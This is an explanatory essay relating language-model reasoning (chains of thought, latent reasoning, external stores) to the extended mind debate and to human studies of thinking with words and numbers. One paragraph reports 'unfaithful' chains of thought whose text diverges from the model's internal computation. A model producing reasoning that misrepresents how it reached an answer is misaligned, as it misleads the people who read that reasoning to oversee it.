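# When language helps an agent think: the extended mind and resource rationality

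## What it means for an agent to think in words

An agent that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the results of the early steps until it needs them later. A person can keep them in the head or on paper, and long multiplication shows the difference. To multiply 347 by 86 on paper, a pupil first multiplies 347 by 6, one digit at a time. Since 7 times 6 is 42, the pupil writes the 2, carries the 4, and continues in this way to get 2,082. The pupil then works out 347 times 80, writes the result, 27,760, on the line below, and adds the two lines to get 29,842. A person can follow the same steps in the head, but has to remember 2,082 while working out 27,760, and can easily lose a digit and have to start again.

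The carried 4, the 2,082 and the 27,760 are intermediate computations, results produced on the way to an answer. Externalising one means putting it outside the process that produced it, in a form the agent can read back, such as pencil marks or words spoken aloud. Knowing the procedure does not remove the need for this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) remarks that people who can easily describe long division may still make mistakes when they divide 12,345 by 42. Writing takes time, however, and the page holds only what someone wrote on it. A pupil's sense that the answer should be near 30,000 stays in the head unless the pupil writes that down too.

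Artificial agents face a version of the same choice. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does. The agents they describe combine a language model with a harness, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, passes its commands to other programs and returns the results. How the language model works determines where such an agent can keep an intermediate computation.

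### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer ones break into pieces. For example, one widely used scheme keeps "summer" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and turns each input token into a list of numbers.

These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in the case of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the list at every position, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". A small network then transforms the list at each position separately. The list of numbers at a given position and layer is called the hidden state.

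From the hidden state at the last position of the top layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. That token joins the end of the text and the whole procedure runs again. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on reasoning without words, puts the loop in two formulas:

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = [x_t;\ \mathrm{emb}(a_t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and $a_t$ is the new token. The second formula appends $\mathrm{emb}(a_t)$, the list of numbers for that token, to the input, so every token the model writes becomes part of its input at the next step.

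The model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called the context window, and this includes what it has just written. The parameters do not change while the model answers, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is in the new input. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore describe the model as a memoryless function from a prompt to an answer. A chatbot can continue a conversation because the surrounding software puts the earlier turns back into the context window each time.

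Within the stack, results move only upward. A later position can use what the lower layers computed at an earlier position, but each such use happens at least one layer higher, and the stack ends after 28 layers. A written token goes back in at the bottom, so if a model has computed 2,082 near the top of the stack, writing it down lets all the layers process that number. *Tyler* makes the stronger claim that, in ordinary text generation, a reasoning state has to pass through a token before it can influence what comes later. This is slightly overstated, since attention gives later positions some access to earlier hidden states, but a state does have to pass through a token to return to the bottom of the stack.

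Picking one token also discards the other information in the model's final hidden state. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, explains that this state may represent several plausible next steps and uncertainty about which is right.

### Three places to keep a result

The agent can leave an intermediate computation in the model's hidden states. This takes no extra tokens and may be enough for a short calculation. But the model has a limited number of layers, and its hidden states are lists of numbers that nobody can read without special tools.

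Latent reasoning lets a model reason for longer without words. *The Weight of Silence* describes a method called Coconut, which doesn't pick a token at each of these steps but feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, where the list of numbers for a word would normally go. In the notation above, the new input is $[x_t;\ z_t]$, where $z_t$ is one or more lists of numbers that need not match any word in the vocabulary. The model can repeat this several times, and only its answer comes out as text.

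The agent can also use its own text. A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer and then reads as input. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how this became standard. In 2022 researchers showed a model a few worked examples with the steps spelled out, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, rose from 16% to 47%. Others soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question also helped.

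Leading models now commonly write such reasoning without any prompting, because their developers train them to. In its 2026 documentation for the model GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it trains its reasoning models to think before they answer, and that they can produce a long chain of thought before they respond to the user. They do not write everything out. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), which compares how several leading models reason, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolves elementary steps internally and puts only the crucial ones into words. A pupil with a pencil does much the same, writing down 2,082 but not the fact that 7 times 6 is 42. (That Astra performs the missing steps internally is an inference from their absence in the text.)

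The remaining place is an external store, meaning files, databases or notes outside the context window that the agent can write to and search. A result kept there can outlast the context window and even the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents use outside resources, describes using such a store as a shift from recall to recognition, because the model no longer has to produce the relevant history from its parameters and only has to recognise and use what a search returns. If the search is poor, the agent may not find the right note even when the store contains it.

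An agent can use all of these in a single task. It might work out a small sum in its hidden states, write a plan in its text, and save the finished part of the work to a file that it reopens the next day.

### Four questions about the words

When an agent writes something down on the way to an answer, there are at least four things one might want to know about the writing:

- Are the words part of the thinking?
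- Do they improve the answer?
- Is the improvement worth what it costs?
- Do they inform anyone else?

These questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a pupil works out 29,842 in their head, then writes out the working because the teacher wants to see it. The writing did not help the pupil reach the answer. Another pupil scribbles down 2,082, forgets it at once, and looks back at it a minute later. That note has a much better claim to be part of the calculation, even though nobody else can read the handwriting.

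Philosophers use the term "constitution" for being part of a cognitive process, as opposed to only causing or supporting it. Whether text can be part of a language model's thinking in this sense is disputed. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that the hidden states carry most of the reasoning and that the written chain is only a partial view of it. Wang makes an exception for systems whose answer must depend on the written steps, for instance because a separate program computes the answer from them. *The Library Theorem* (2026) makes a claim about constitution for external stores, treating a language model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, provided the model consults the files and does not answer from its parameters.

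In experiments, the words sometimes improve the answer and sometimes make it worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases of "overthinking", in which redundant chains of thought hurt performance. Even a clear improvement doesn't settle whether the words are part of the agent's thinking. A model that writes 200 tokens before its answer has run its layers 200 more times, and the extra computation might account for the gain whatever the tokens were. Wang points to experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. This is a good reason to distinguish the content of the text, the hidden states, and the amount of computation when interpreting any result about chains of thought.

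Thinking in words takes time and energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how much of each Qwen3-1.7B uses on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre processor, when it serves one user with a context of about 16,000 tokens. Each token took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules. At that rate, a chain of a thousand tokens takes about two seconds and uses about a kilojoule, which hardly matters for a single question but adds up for an agent that reasons before every action. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) reports that an agent takes about 100 microseconds to access a store inside its own process and about 110 milliseconds to access one across a network. The two papers measured different systems, so the comparison is rough, but the network lookup takes about as long as writing fifty tokens, and the local one about a twentieth as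 long as writing a single token.

The time it takes a model to write a chain of thought can change while everything else about the words stays the same. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a chip to compete with the B300, and they estimate that it would cut the time for an average reasoned answer to a financial question from 1.68 seconds to 44 milliseconds. The chip has not been made yet, but if it performs as they expect, chains of thought that are too slow to be worth writing today could become worth writing. They would be no more a part of the model's thinking than they were before.

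Whether a chain of thought informs anyone else is a further question. As *Capable yet Parsimonious* notes, closed commercial systems hide their raw chains of thought, so the model reads words that the user never sees. A chain that people can read may still diverge from the model's internal computation, which Hu and colleagues call "unfaithfulness". Anyone who reads such a chain to find out how the model reached its answer will be misled, even if the answer is correct.

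Two theories that predate these systems address different questions from this list. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the head, such as digits on paper, can be part of a person's thinking. Its test, the parity principle, is that a process in the world is cognitive if it would count as cognitive when done in the head.

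The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource rationality as an account of human thinking. On this account, the best way of thinking is the one that gives the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes.

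## The extended mind thesis and its critics

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers defend two claims. The first is that part of a process such as rotating a shape or multiplying two numbers can take place outside the head. The second is that beliefs can consist partly of things like the writing in a notebook. Each claim needs its own argument, because a reader could accept that a pupil's pencil marks are part of a calculation and still deny that any notebook contains anyone's beliefs.

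### Rotating shapes in the head and on a screen

The argument about processes begins with a person who looks at shapes on a computer screen and has to say whether each one would fit into a socket. Clark and Chalmers describe three versions of the task:

- The person rotates the shape mentally.
- The person can rotate the shape mentally or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is faster.
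- At some time in the future, the person has a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer did, and can choose between the implant and ordinary mental rotation.

Clark and Chalmers take rotation by implant to be a cognitive process, and they stipulate that the implant performs the same computation as the computer. If the implant's rotation is cognitive, the only apparent reason to deny that the computer's is too is that it happens outside the skull, but the dispute is about whether cognition can extend beyond the skull.

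People already use such a button in the video game Tetris, where players turn and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that a player can turn a shape by 90 degrees on screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, and they allow another 200 for selecting the key. They estimate that the same rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head. This rough estimate comes from a pilot study of three players, who saw two shapes side by side and pressed one of two buttons to report whether they were the same or mirror images. The reaction times include recognising the shapes and pressing the button, so the rotation itself may well take less time.

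Kirsh and Maglio were mainly interested in why players press the key. They call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent physically closer to a goal, and epistemic if it is mainly to make thinking easier, by reducing how much the agent has to remember, the number of steps to work through or the chance of error. Writing down 2,082 in the middle of a multiplication is an epistemic action. A Tetris player who turned shapes only to place them would turn a shape with four orientations one and a half times on average, but real players turned them more. Players also turned some shapes before they were fully visible, which reveals the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early. They did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to several different shapes, and a player who doesn't yet know what the shape is can hardly be turning it into its final position.

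Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to the parity principle, that whatever would count as cognitive in the head is cognitive outside it too. Applied to the button, the argument runs:

1. Rotating a shape with the implant is a cognitive process.
2. Rotating it with the button is the same process in a different place.
3. Place alone cannot decide whether a process is cognitive.
4. So rotating a shape with the button is, while it lasts, part of the player's cognitive process.

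The premise about the implant is open to question. As Akagi (2009) points out in a dissertation on the thesis, being inside the head can't make the implant cognitive, since a stone inside someone's head wouldn't be cognitive. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian who is born with the fast rotation machinery, and expects everyone to call the Martian's rotations mental. This strengthens the intuition that the implant's rotations are mental too, but doesn't prove it. The button and the implant may also differ in more than place, because the player has to look at the screen to get the button's result. Clark answers that if the player and the computer form one system, the result never leaves that system, and looking at it is more like introspection. He concedes that both sides risk assuming what they want to prove here.

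Clark and Chalmers call the player and the computer a coupled system. Each affects the other, both help to produce the behaviour, and taking the button away would make the player do worse, just as losing part of the brain would. They say the same of a Scrabble player who shuffles tiles to find a word, and they regard language as one of the main ways people form such systems. Their view differs from the older view of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings and history. In Putnam and Burge's examples, the relevant facts may be far away or long past, and two people can behave identically even though those facts differ. A change to the rotation button, by contrast, immediately affects what the player does.

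Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with the objection that a person's real cognitive abilities are the ones the person can take anywhere, which would exclude the button because it stays behind with the computer. But they imagine modules that people could plug into their brains for extra short-term memory, and think that such a module would take part in cognition while it was in place. Requiring portability would not confine cognition to the skull either, since people always have their fingers to count on and could always carry a calculator. They conclude that the relevant requirement is reliable coupling, meaning that the resource is generally there when the person needs it. It does not have to be available at every moment, since sleep, drink and injury interrupt the brain too.

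### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that all this is compatible with beliefs being entirely in the head. Their argument about beliefs starts with Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

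Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Most beliefs are like this, since people hold them without thinking about them at the time. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also had his belief before he opened the notebook:

1. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding reasoning and action.
2. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as the address in Inga's memory plays for her.
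3. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while the notebook is closed.

The obvious alternative is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers respond that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because Inga uses her memory without thinking about it. If Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, the extra step is unnecessary in his case too.

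They then introduce Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in their beliefs is not in their heads. The example illustrates this conclusion but does not add much support for it, because a critic can hold that Otto forms his belief only when he reads his notebook. On that view, the two men believe the same thing until they open their notebooks, and from then on their brains differ too.

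Four features of the case persuade Clark and Chalmers that the notebook holds beliefs:

- Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are sure that the first three conditions matter but unsure about past acceptance, because a person might acquire an ordinary belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The conditions come in degrees, and Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases may have no definite answer. They also allow that one member of a very close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs. The conditions apply as readily to an artificial agent's saved files.

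### Whether coupling is enough

A well-known objection, from Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that something can affect a cognitive process, continuously and in both directions, without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa illustrate this with a joke in which Clark, asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, answers, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They also give the example of the circulatory system, where the heart and blood vessels constantly affect what happens in the kidneys, but only the kidneys filter the blood. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add that defenders of the thesis neglect the "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive.

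The objection does succeed against one of Clark and Chalmers' remarks, that the player does worse without the button. The player also does worse in the dark, and nobody thinks the light bulb is part of the player's mind. But the parity argument requires that the process would count as cognitive if it happened inside the head, and producing light would not. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the critic Fred Adams) and Maher agree that the main argument doesn't confuse coupling with constitution, but they think the objection raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system must engage in meaningful activity and take responsibility for it as a whole. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis against Fred Adams and Aizawa's two charges.

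Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a single neuron is a cognitive system on its own, and that what matters is whether the notebook plays a cognitive role in the larger system that includes Otto. This answers the objection about the pencil, because a pencil, like a neuron, doesn't have to think to be part of a system that does. But the reply doesn't provide a way to decide which parts of the larger system play a cognitive role.

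Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition involves representations that do not get their meaning from convention. The words "53rd Street" in the notebook mean what they do because of how English speakers use them, whereas brain states supposedly need no such agreement. Clark doubts that the distinction is clear but grants it for the sake of argument. He asks the reader to imagine two overlapping circles to work out how two sets are related. The overlap stands for shared members by convention, yet imagining the circles is plainly thinking. Clark also quotes Adams and Aizawa's admission that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve non-conventional meaning. If only some parts of a cognitive process need it, Otto's brain can supply those parts and the notebook others.

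Keith Butler objected that the brain always makes the final decision. Clark answers that, by that standard, only the part of the brain that makes final decisions would belong to the mind, and Inga's stored memories would be excluded along with Otto's notebook. Kim Sterelny objected that a notebook is in a public space where other people can tamper with it, so people have reason to check what they read in a way they don't check what they remember. Clark accepts that this matters, and says that if Otto started to double-check his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. So a person's trust in a resource helps determine where their mind ends, which some readers will find harder to accept than the original thesis.

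### Notebooks and human memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, uses the psychology of memory to argue that the notebook does not do the same job as memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of pairs, such as the names of married couples. The experimenter then tells them that the couples have divorced and remarried, so that John, who was with Sally, is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old ones interfere. Someone who writes "John, Mary" in a notebook and reads it off when asked does not have this interference.

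Human memory also has helpful features that the notebook lacks. People who make up their own sentence to connect "cow" and "ball" remember the pair better than people who read somebody else's sentence, but a notebook entry is equally easy to look up no matter who composed it. People can also follow a long conversation because they keep track of it in their heads. Rupert remarks that anyone who tried to do this on paper would be frantically writing and turning pages while the other person waited. He does not regard these differences as superficial, because memory researchers study learning speeds and patterns of interference. He doubts that a category of memory broad enough to cover any kind of access to stored information would explain much.

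Rupert also thinks that a more modest theory, the hypothesis of embedded cognition, can explain everything that impressed Clark and Chalmers. It holds that thinking takes place in the organism but depends heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things around it. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. You don't need a detailed mental picture of the room to find them, because you can just look for the one thing that is alive. The room makes the problem easier without becoming part of your mind. In the same way, a pupil who multiplies on paper is a thinker using a tool. Everybody already believes in thinkers and tools, so Rupert argues that the extended theory has to explain something more to be worth adopting. The fact that we cannot understand thinking without its surroundings does not make them part of it. We also have to know about the German economy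 of the 1920s to understand the German invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark responds to similar objections from others, though he does not answer Rupert by name. He never meant that notebooks and memories work alike in detail. A clever questioner might distort a witness's memory of a car's colour and could not distort a written note in the same way, but whatever the witness retrieves, from memory or from a note, will guide what they say next. If stored information had to behave just like human memory to count as belief, an alien with slightly faster or more reliable recall would have no beliefs. Clark adds that mechanisms inside the brain may differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook.

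The alien example gives us good reason to think that a creature can have beliefs without the quirks of human memory. It is less effective against embedded cognition, because Rupert can accept it and still ask what we gain by locating Otto's beliefs on paper. Clark and Chalmers say we gain simplicity, since we can explain Otto's walk to the museum in the same way as Inga's. But if Otto used his notebook in the experiment with the couples and Inga did not, their results would differ, and we would have to explain the difference by mentioning that he was reading the answers. Which theory gives the better explanation therefore depends on whether we are explaining the walk or the test.

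### How much would count as mind

Clark defends the thesis by describing the role of belief coarsely. Stored information counts as a belief if a person typically trusts it and it guides what they do in roughly the usual way. But this description may fit too many things. Rupert gives the example of directory assistance, the telephone service that looks up people's numbers. Otto can call it whenever he needs a number, he gets the answer easily, and he believes what the operator tells him. If these three of the four conditions were enough, he would already believe the correct telephone number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of.

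The condition that Otto must have consciously accepted the information in the past would exclude these numbers. But Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that condition, and Rupert objects that it gives the inner thinker a special status after all, because conscious acceptance happens inside the head. Rupert says a defender of the thesis could consistently accept this, but the notebook would then look more like a tool that the inner thinker uses.

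Clark leaves out past acceptance when he restates the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*. The remaining three require that the resource be reliably available and typically used, that the person more or less automatically trust it, and that it be easy to access. Clark believes that these conditions rule out a book in one's home library. He believes they also rule out Google on a mobile phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find there. But they don't obviously rule out directory assistance, which Otto trusts. They also seem to allow a person who automatically trusts whatever they find on Google to acquire millions of beliefs by buying a phone.

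Mark Sprevak, as Akagi reports, takes this further. Sprevak argues that if we describe mental states coarsely enough to cover those of aliens, the books in a library become beliefs of anyone in the building. He takes this to refute both the extended mind thesis and functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. Akagi replies that Sprevak has confused the claim about cognition with the claim about belief, and defends a modest version of the claim about cognition, based on what computation a process performs.

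That separation does help, because the 2,082 that a pupil writes down goes straight into the next step of one particular calculation. We can accept it as part of that calculation without deciding what the pupil believes when in a library. The claim about processes therefore withstands this objection better than the claim about beliefs, although embedded cognition remains an alternative to both.

### From parity to complementarity

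Some defenders of the thesis no longer rely on similarity between notebooks and brains. Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, describes how John Sutton and Richard Menary came to emphasise complementarity, the idea that inner and outer resources achieve more together because they are different. For Sutton, outside resources do not have to copy the formats or functions of anything in the head. Menary stresses that learning to handle external symbols according to rules changes what people can do. Clark had already called this the more interesting argument in 1998. The pupil recognises at a glance that 7 times 6 is 42, which paper can't do, but uses the paper to store 2,082 because human memory is bad at keeping a number unchanged for as long as it is needed. If the thesis rests on complementarity, the differences that Rupert lists are no longer a problem for it.

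Wheeler notes that some critics misunderstood the parity principle. To apply it, we imagine finding the notebook's way of storing information inside a head and consider whether it would count as cognitive there, regardless of whether it resembles human memory.

But Wheeler does not think that complementarity establishes the thesis. A supporter of embedded cognition can agree that paper and brain have different strengths, and that pupils have to learn to combine them, and still regard the paper as a prop. Wheeler also doesn't think that common sense will settle the matter, because the common-sense view is that the mind is in the head. People might be outraged if someone stole the notebook in which Darwin sketched the tree of life, but not because they thought the thief had taken part of Darwin's mind.

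Wheeler therefore agrees with Adams and Aizawa that the debate needs a mark of the cognitive, but he believes that it could favour extension. His example is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a physical system which combines and manipulates symbols according to rules has what it needs for intelligent action. Newell and Simon had the brain in mind, but a brain that is good at recognising patterns and symbols on paper might together form such a system, and the paper would then be as much a part of it as the brain. Wheeler does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that a mark of the cognitive could work in this way. Clark is sceptical because scientists would develop any such mark from the examples they already regard as cognitive, which are mostly things that brains do, so it would tend to favour the brain from the start.

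Without an agreed criterion for what counts as cognitive, supporters and critics of the extended mind thesis can watch a pupil do a sum on paper and describe it differently, even if they agree about what the pupil wrote, how long it took and whether the paper helped.

### Whether the button is worth pressing

None of these arguments helps anyone decide when to use a notebook. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, so is Twin Otto's, even though the street written in it is wrong. The timings from Tetris don't affect the parity argument either. A button that took five seconds to rotate a shape would still count as cognitive if an equally slow implant would, even though the player would be unwise to press it.

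Kirsh and Maglio do consider an action's drawbacks. A player who moves a shape aside and then back again loses time, so the move makes sense only if what the player learns is worth more than that time. In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland discuss the possibility that extra rotations prime the player's memory, which would reduce the need for mental rotation.

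Whether this helps may depend on the player's skill. *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* reports that people learning Tetris undid a larger share of their moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, examined a much wider range of ability, with 59 players and 173 games, and found that the best players made few such moves. By the two loosest of their five criteria, the moves became more common among weaker players as scores rose, and then became rarer. Their version of the game showed each shape in full as soon as it appeared, so players had no reason to turn it early to see the rest. It is also hard to tell from key presses whether a player was gathering information or had changed their mind. But Destefano and colleagues expected the result, because practice makes mental processes faster, so pressing the key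 saves less time. A player who could rotate a shape mentally in 200 milliseconds would have no reason to take 300 using the button, even if both rotations were equally part of the player's thinking.

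## Language as an external medium for thought

People can use language in almost any kind of thinking, while the rotate button in Tetris does only one job. Clark and Chalmers give the examples of a group brainstorming around a table and a philosopher who thinks best by writing, developing her ideas as she goes. They allow that one person might have done the same work without speaking or writing, but with much more difficulty. The philosopher reaches her finished idea by writing a sentence, seeing what is wrong with it and writing another, whereas the pupil who writes down 2,082 already has the number and only needs to keep it.

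She can learn in this way even though she put everything on the page herself. Clark and Chalmers compare this to how fish swim so efficiently, partly by exploiting eddies in the water. Some eddies form where water hits a rock, but the fish makes others with well-timed flaps of its tail. People likewise grow up surrounded by other people's words, add their own, and react to what they have just said or written. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the brain develops in ways that rely on this supply of words, and that language may have evolved partly for this purpose. The comparison shows that an agent can benefit from something it made itself, but not that writers actually do, or that the eddies are part of the fish.

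Clark and Chalmers conclude that language complements our inner states rather than mirroring them. If it mirrored them, a philosopher could write down only the thoughts she already had.

### Words as tools

In several later papers, Clark tried to explain what the complement adds. *Magic Words* (1998) opens by comparing words to sextants, maps and slide rules, which carry out or simplify part of a calculation. *Material Symbols* (2006) contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that understanding a sentence means translating it into an inner code called Mentalese. On Fodor's view, the sentence itself has no further role once the brain has translated it.

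Clark compares words to a spade. A gardener and a spade do different parts of the digging, so the gardener digs without forming an inner copy of the spade. Words are likewise useful because they are compact and keep the same form in different contexts, features that the brain's own representations may lack. On this view, people keep using the words themselves, or mental images of them, after understanding what the words mean.

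Sheba, a chimpanzee who had learned numerals, provides a simple example. She sat with another chimpanzee, Sarah, in front of two plates of treats, and Sarah received whichever plate Sheba pointed to. Sheba kept pointing to the larger pile, so she got the smaller one. When the treats came in containers with numerals on the lids, she pointed to the smaller number and got more treats. The experimenters think the sight of the food had been controlling her choice. If so, the numerals helped because they represented the amount of food and almost nothing else about it.

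Clark's favourite example is an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen with chimpanzees that had learned no language. The experimenters taught them to associate one plastic token, say a yellow triangle, with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups. A different token, say a red circle, went with pairs of different objects, such as a shoe and a cup. The experimenters then took the tokens away and showed the chimpanzees two pairs at once. The task was to judge whether the relation within one pair was the same as the relation within the other. Two cups and two shoes match, because each is a pair of identical things, even though cups look nothing like shoes. Only the chimpanzees that had trained with tokens were able to learn this. Thompson and colleagues suggest that they did it as follows:

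1. The two cups remind the chimpanzee of the yellow triangle.
2. The two shoes also remind it of the yellow triangle.
3. The chimpanzee compares the two remembered triangles and sees that they are the same.

This turns a hard comparison between relations into an easy comparison between shapes. However, the idea that the chimpanzees remember the triangles is a conjecture. The training might instead have taught them to pay attention to sameness, which they could then notice without thinking of a triangle. Plastic tokens are not a language, since they have no grammar and the chimpanzees did not use them to talk to anyone. The experiment therefore supports a claim about symbols in general rather than words in particular.

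### Thoughts that stay still

In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006), Clark argues that putting a thought into words creates an object that the thinker and other people can perceive, and therefore think about. Once a philosopher has written down an argument, she can ask whether the second sentence follows from the first, look for the weakest step, and show the page to a colleague. She can do this even if she had no thoughts about her own thinking when she began. Clark suggests that people may need language to criticise their own reasoning or to work out the conditions under which they think best.

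Clark uses neural-network models of memory to explain why an unwritten thought is harder to examine than a written one. In these models, what a system recalls depends on the recent context, and new information changes similar items already stored. This is often useful, but it makes it hard to remember a long argument without altering it. A written premise stays the same even though the writer's memory of it may change.

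Clark does not support this with an experiment, and the claim that nobody could examine their own reasoning without language goes well beyond the argument. It is much more plausible that a fixed record helps people find mistakes. A pupil who writes 29,482 at the bottom of the sum can check it against the lines above and see that two digits are swapped. But the record helps only if it captures what matters about the thought, and describing a memory in words can make the memory worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

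### Matching quantities without number words

Clark proposes that number words can be parts of thoughts. Most people can picture two toys, but their picture of 98 toys is no different from their picture of 97. Drawing on work by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, Clark suggests that the thought that there are 98 toys on the table includes the word "ninety-eight", or a mental image of it, along with a rough sense of how many that is and the knowledge that each number word names a different quantity. On this view, the brain needs no further representation of exactly 98. As evidence, Clark cites an experiment in which Dehaene and colleagues trained Russian-English bilinguals on exact and approximate sums in one of their languages. The participants later solved the exact sums faster in that language, but the language made no difference for the approximate sums.

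If exact numbers depend on words, people without number words should have difficulty with them. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested this with the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon. In one of two experiments, they checked whether the language had any number words. When they put out spools of thread one at a time, from one to ten, all six speakers they asked used the word *hói* for a single spool. But when they started with ten spools and took them away, some of the four speakers they asked used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", and no speaker used any word that consistently meant "one".

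In the other experiment, which came just before, fourteen adults had to put out as many balloons as there were spools. (Nine of them did the task with the cup.)

| Task | What the experimenter did with the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Put them in an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Uneven | Put them in a line in irregular groups | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Orthogonal | Put them in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
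| Hidden | Put them in a line and then hid them behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Nuts in a can | Dropped them one by one into a cup the participant could not see into | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The high scores on one-to-one matching are evidence against the idea that number words create the concept of exact quantity. The Pirahã understood that one balloon too many or too few was wrong. But they could match the line by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing how many there were, because the visible spools served as a record of the number. When the spools were hidden, the Pirahã had to remember the number, and their errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. The typical spread of their answers was then about 15% of the true number, or a little over one balloon for a set of eight.

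The result on the orthogonal task is more surprising because the spools remained in view. Participants still had to carry the number from one line to another, or keep track of which spool went with which balloon. Frank and colleagues note that someone could do this without words by using fingers as placeholders, but the Pirahã had no practice in such methods. The researchers therefore describe number words as a technology for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space. On this account, the word "eight" helps a person keep track of a quantity roughly as the row of spools helped the Pirahã, but it works even when there are no objects to look at.

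Some researchers doubted these results. In an earlier study, Peter Gordon had found that the Pirahã made errors even in one-to-one matching. Frank and colleagues suspect that they made these errors because Gordon used batteries, which could roll about on the uneven surface. According to *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, Dehaene did not believe the new findings, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, gives language a larger role, in recognising exact quantities above three.

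The Pirahã differ from English speakers in many ways besides vocabulary, any of which might have affected their scores. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) addressed this in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* by giving English speakers the matching tasks while preventing them from counting. The English speakers then performed like the Pirahã. They had used numbers all their lives, so this is good evidence that number words help people when they are using them, and that knowing the words does not permanently change how people perceive quantities.

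### Is language necessary for thought?

Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson, who worked on both of these studies, are also prominent critics of the idea that people think in language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) maintain that none of the forms of thought that researchers have tested requires language. Part of their evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can neither produce nor understand sentences, but can still plan, reason about causes, work out what another person believes, and do arithmetic and, in one man's case, algebra.

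Their other main evidence comes from brain imaging. Researchers find the areas of a person's brain that respond to sentences, then observe them while the person does arithmetic, solves a logic problem or reads computer code. These areas remain largely inactive. Fedorenko and colleagues add that language does not guarantee good reasoning, since some people with genetic disorders such as Down syndrome have an intellectual disability even though their basic command of words and grammar is intact.

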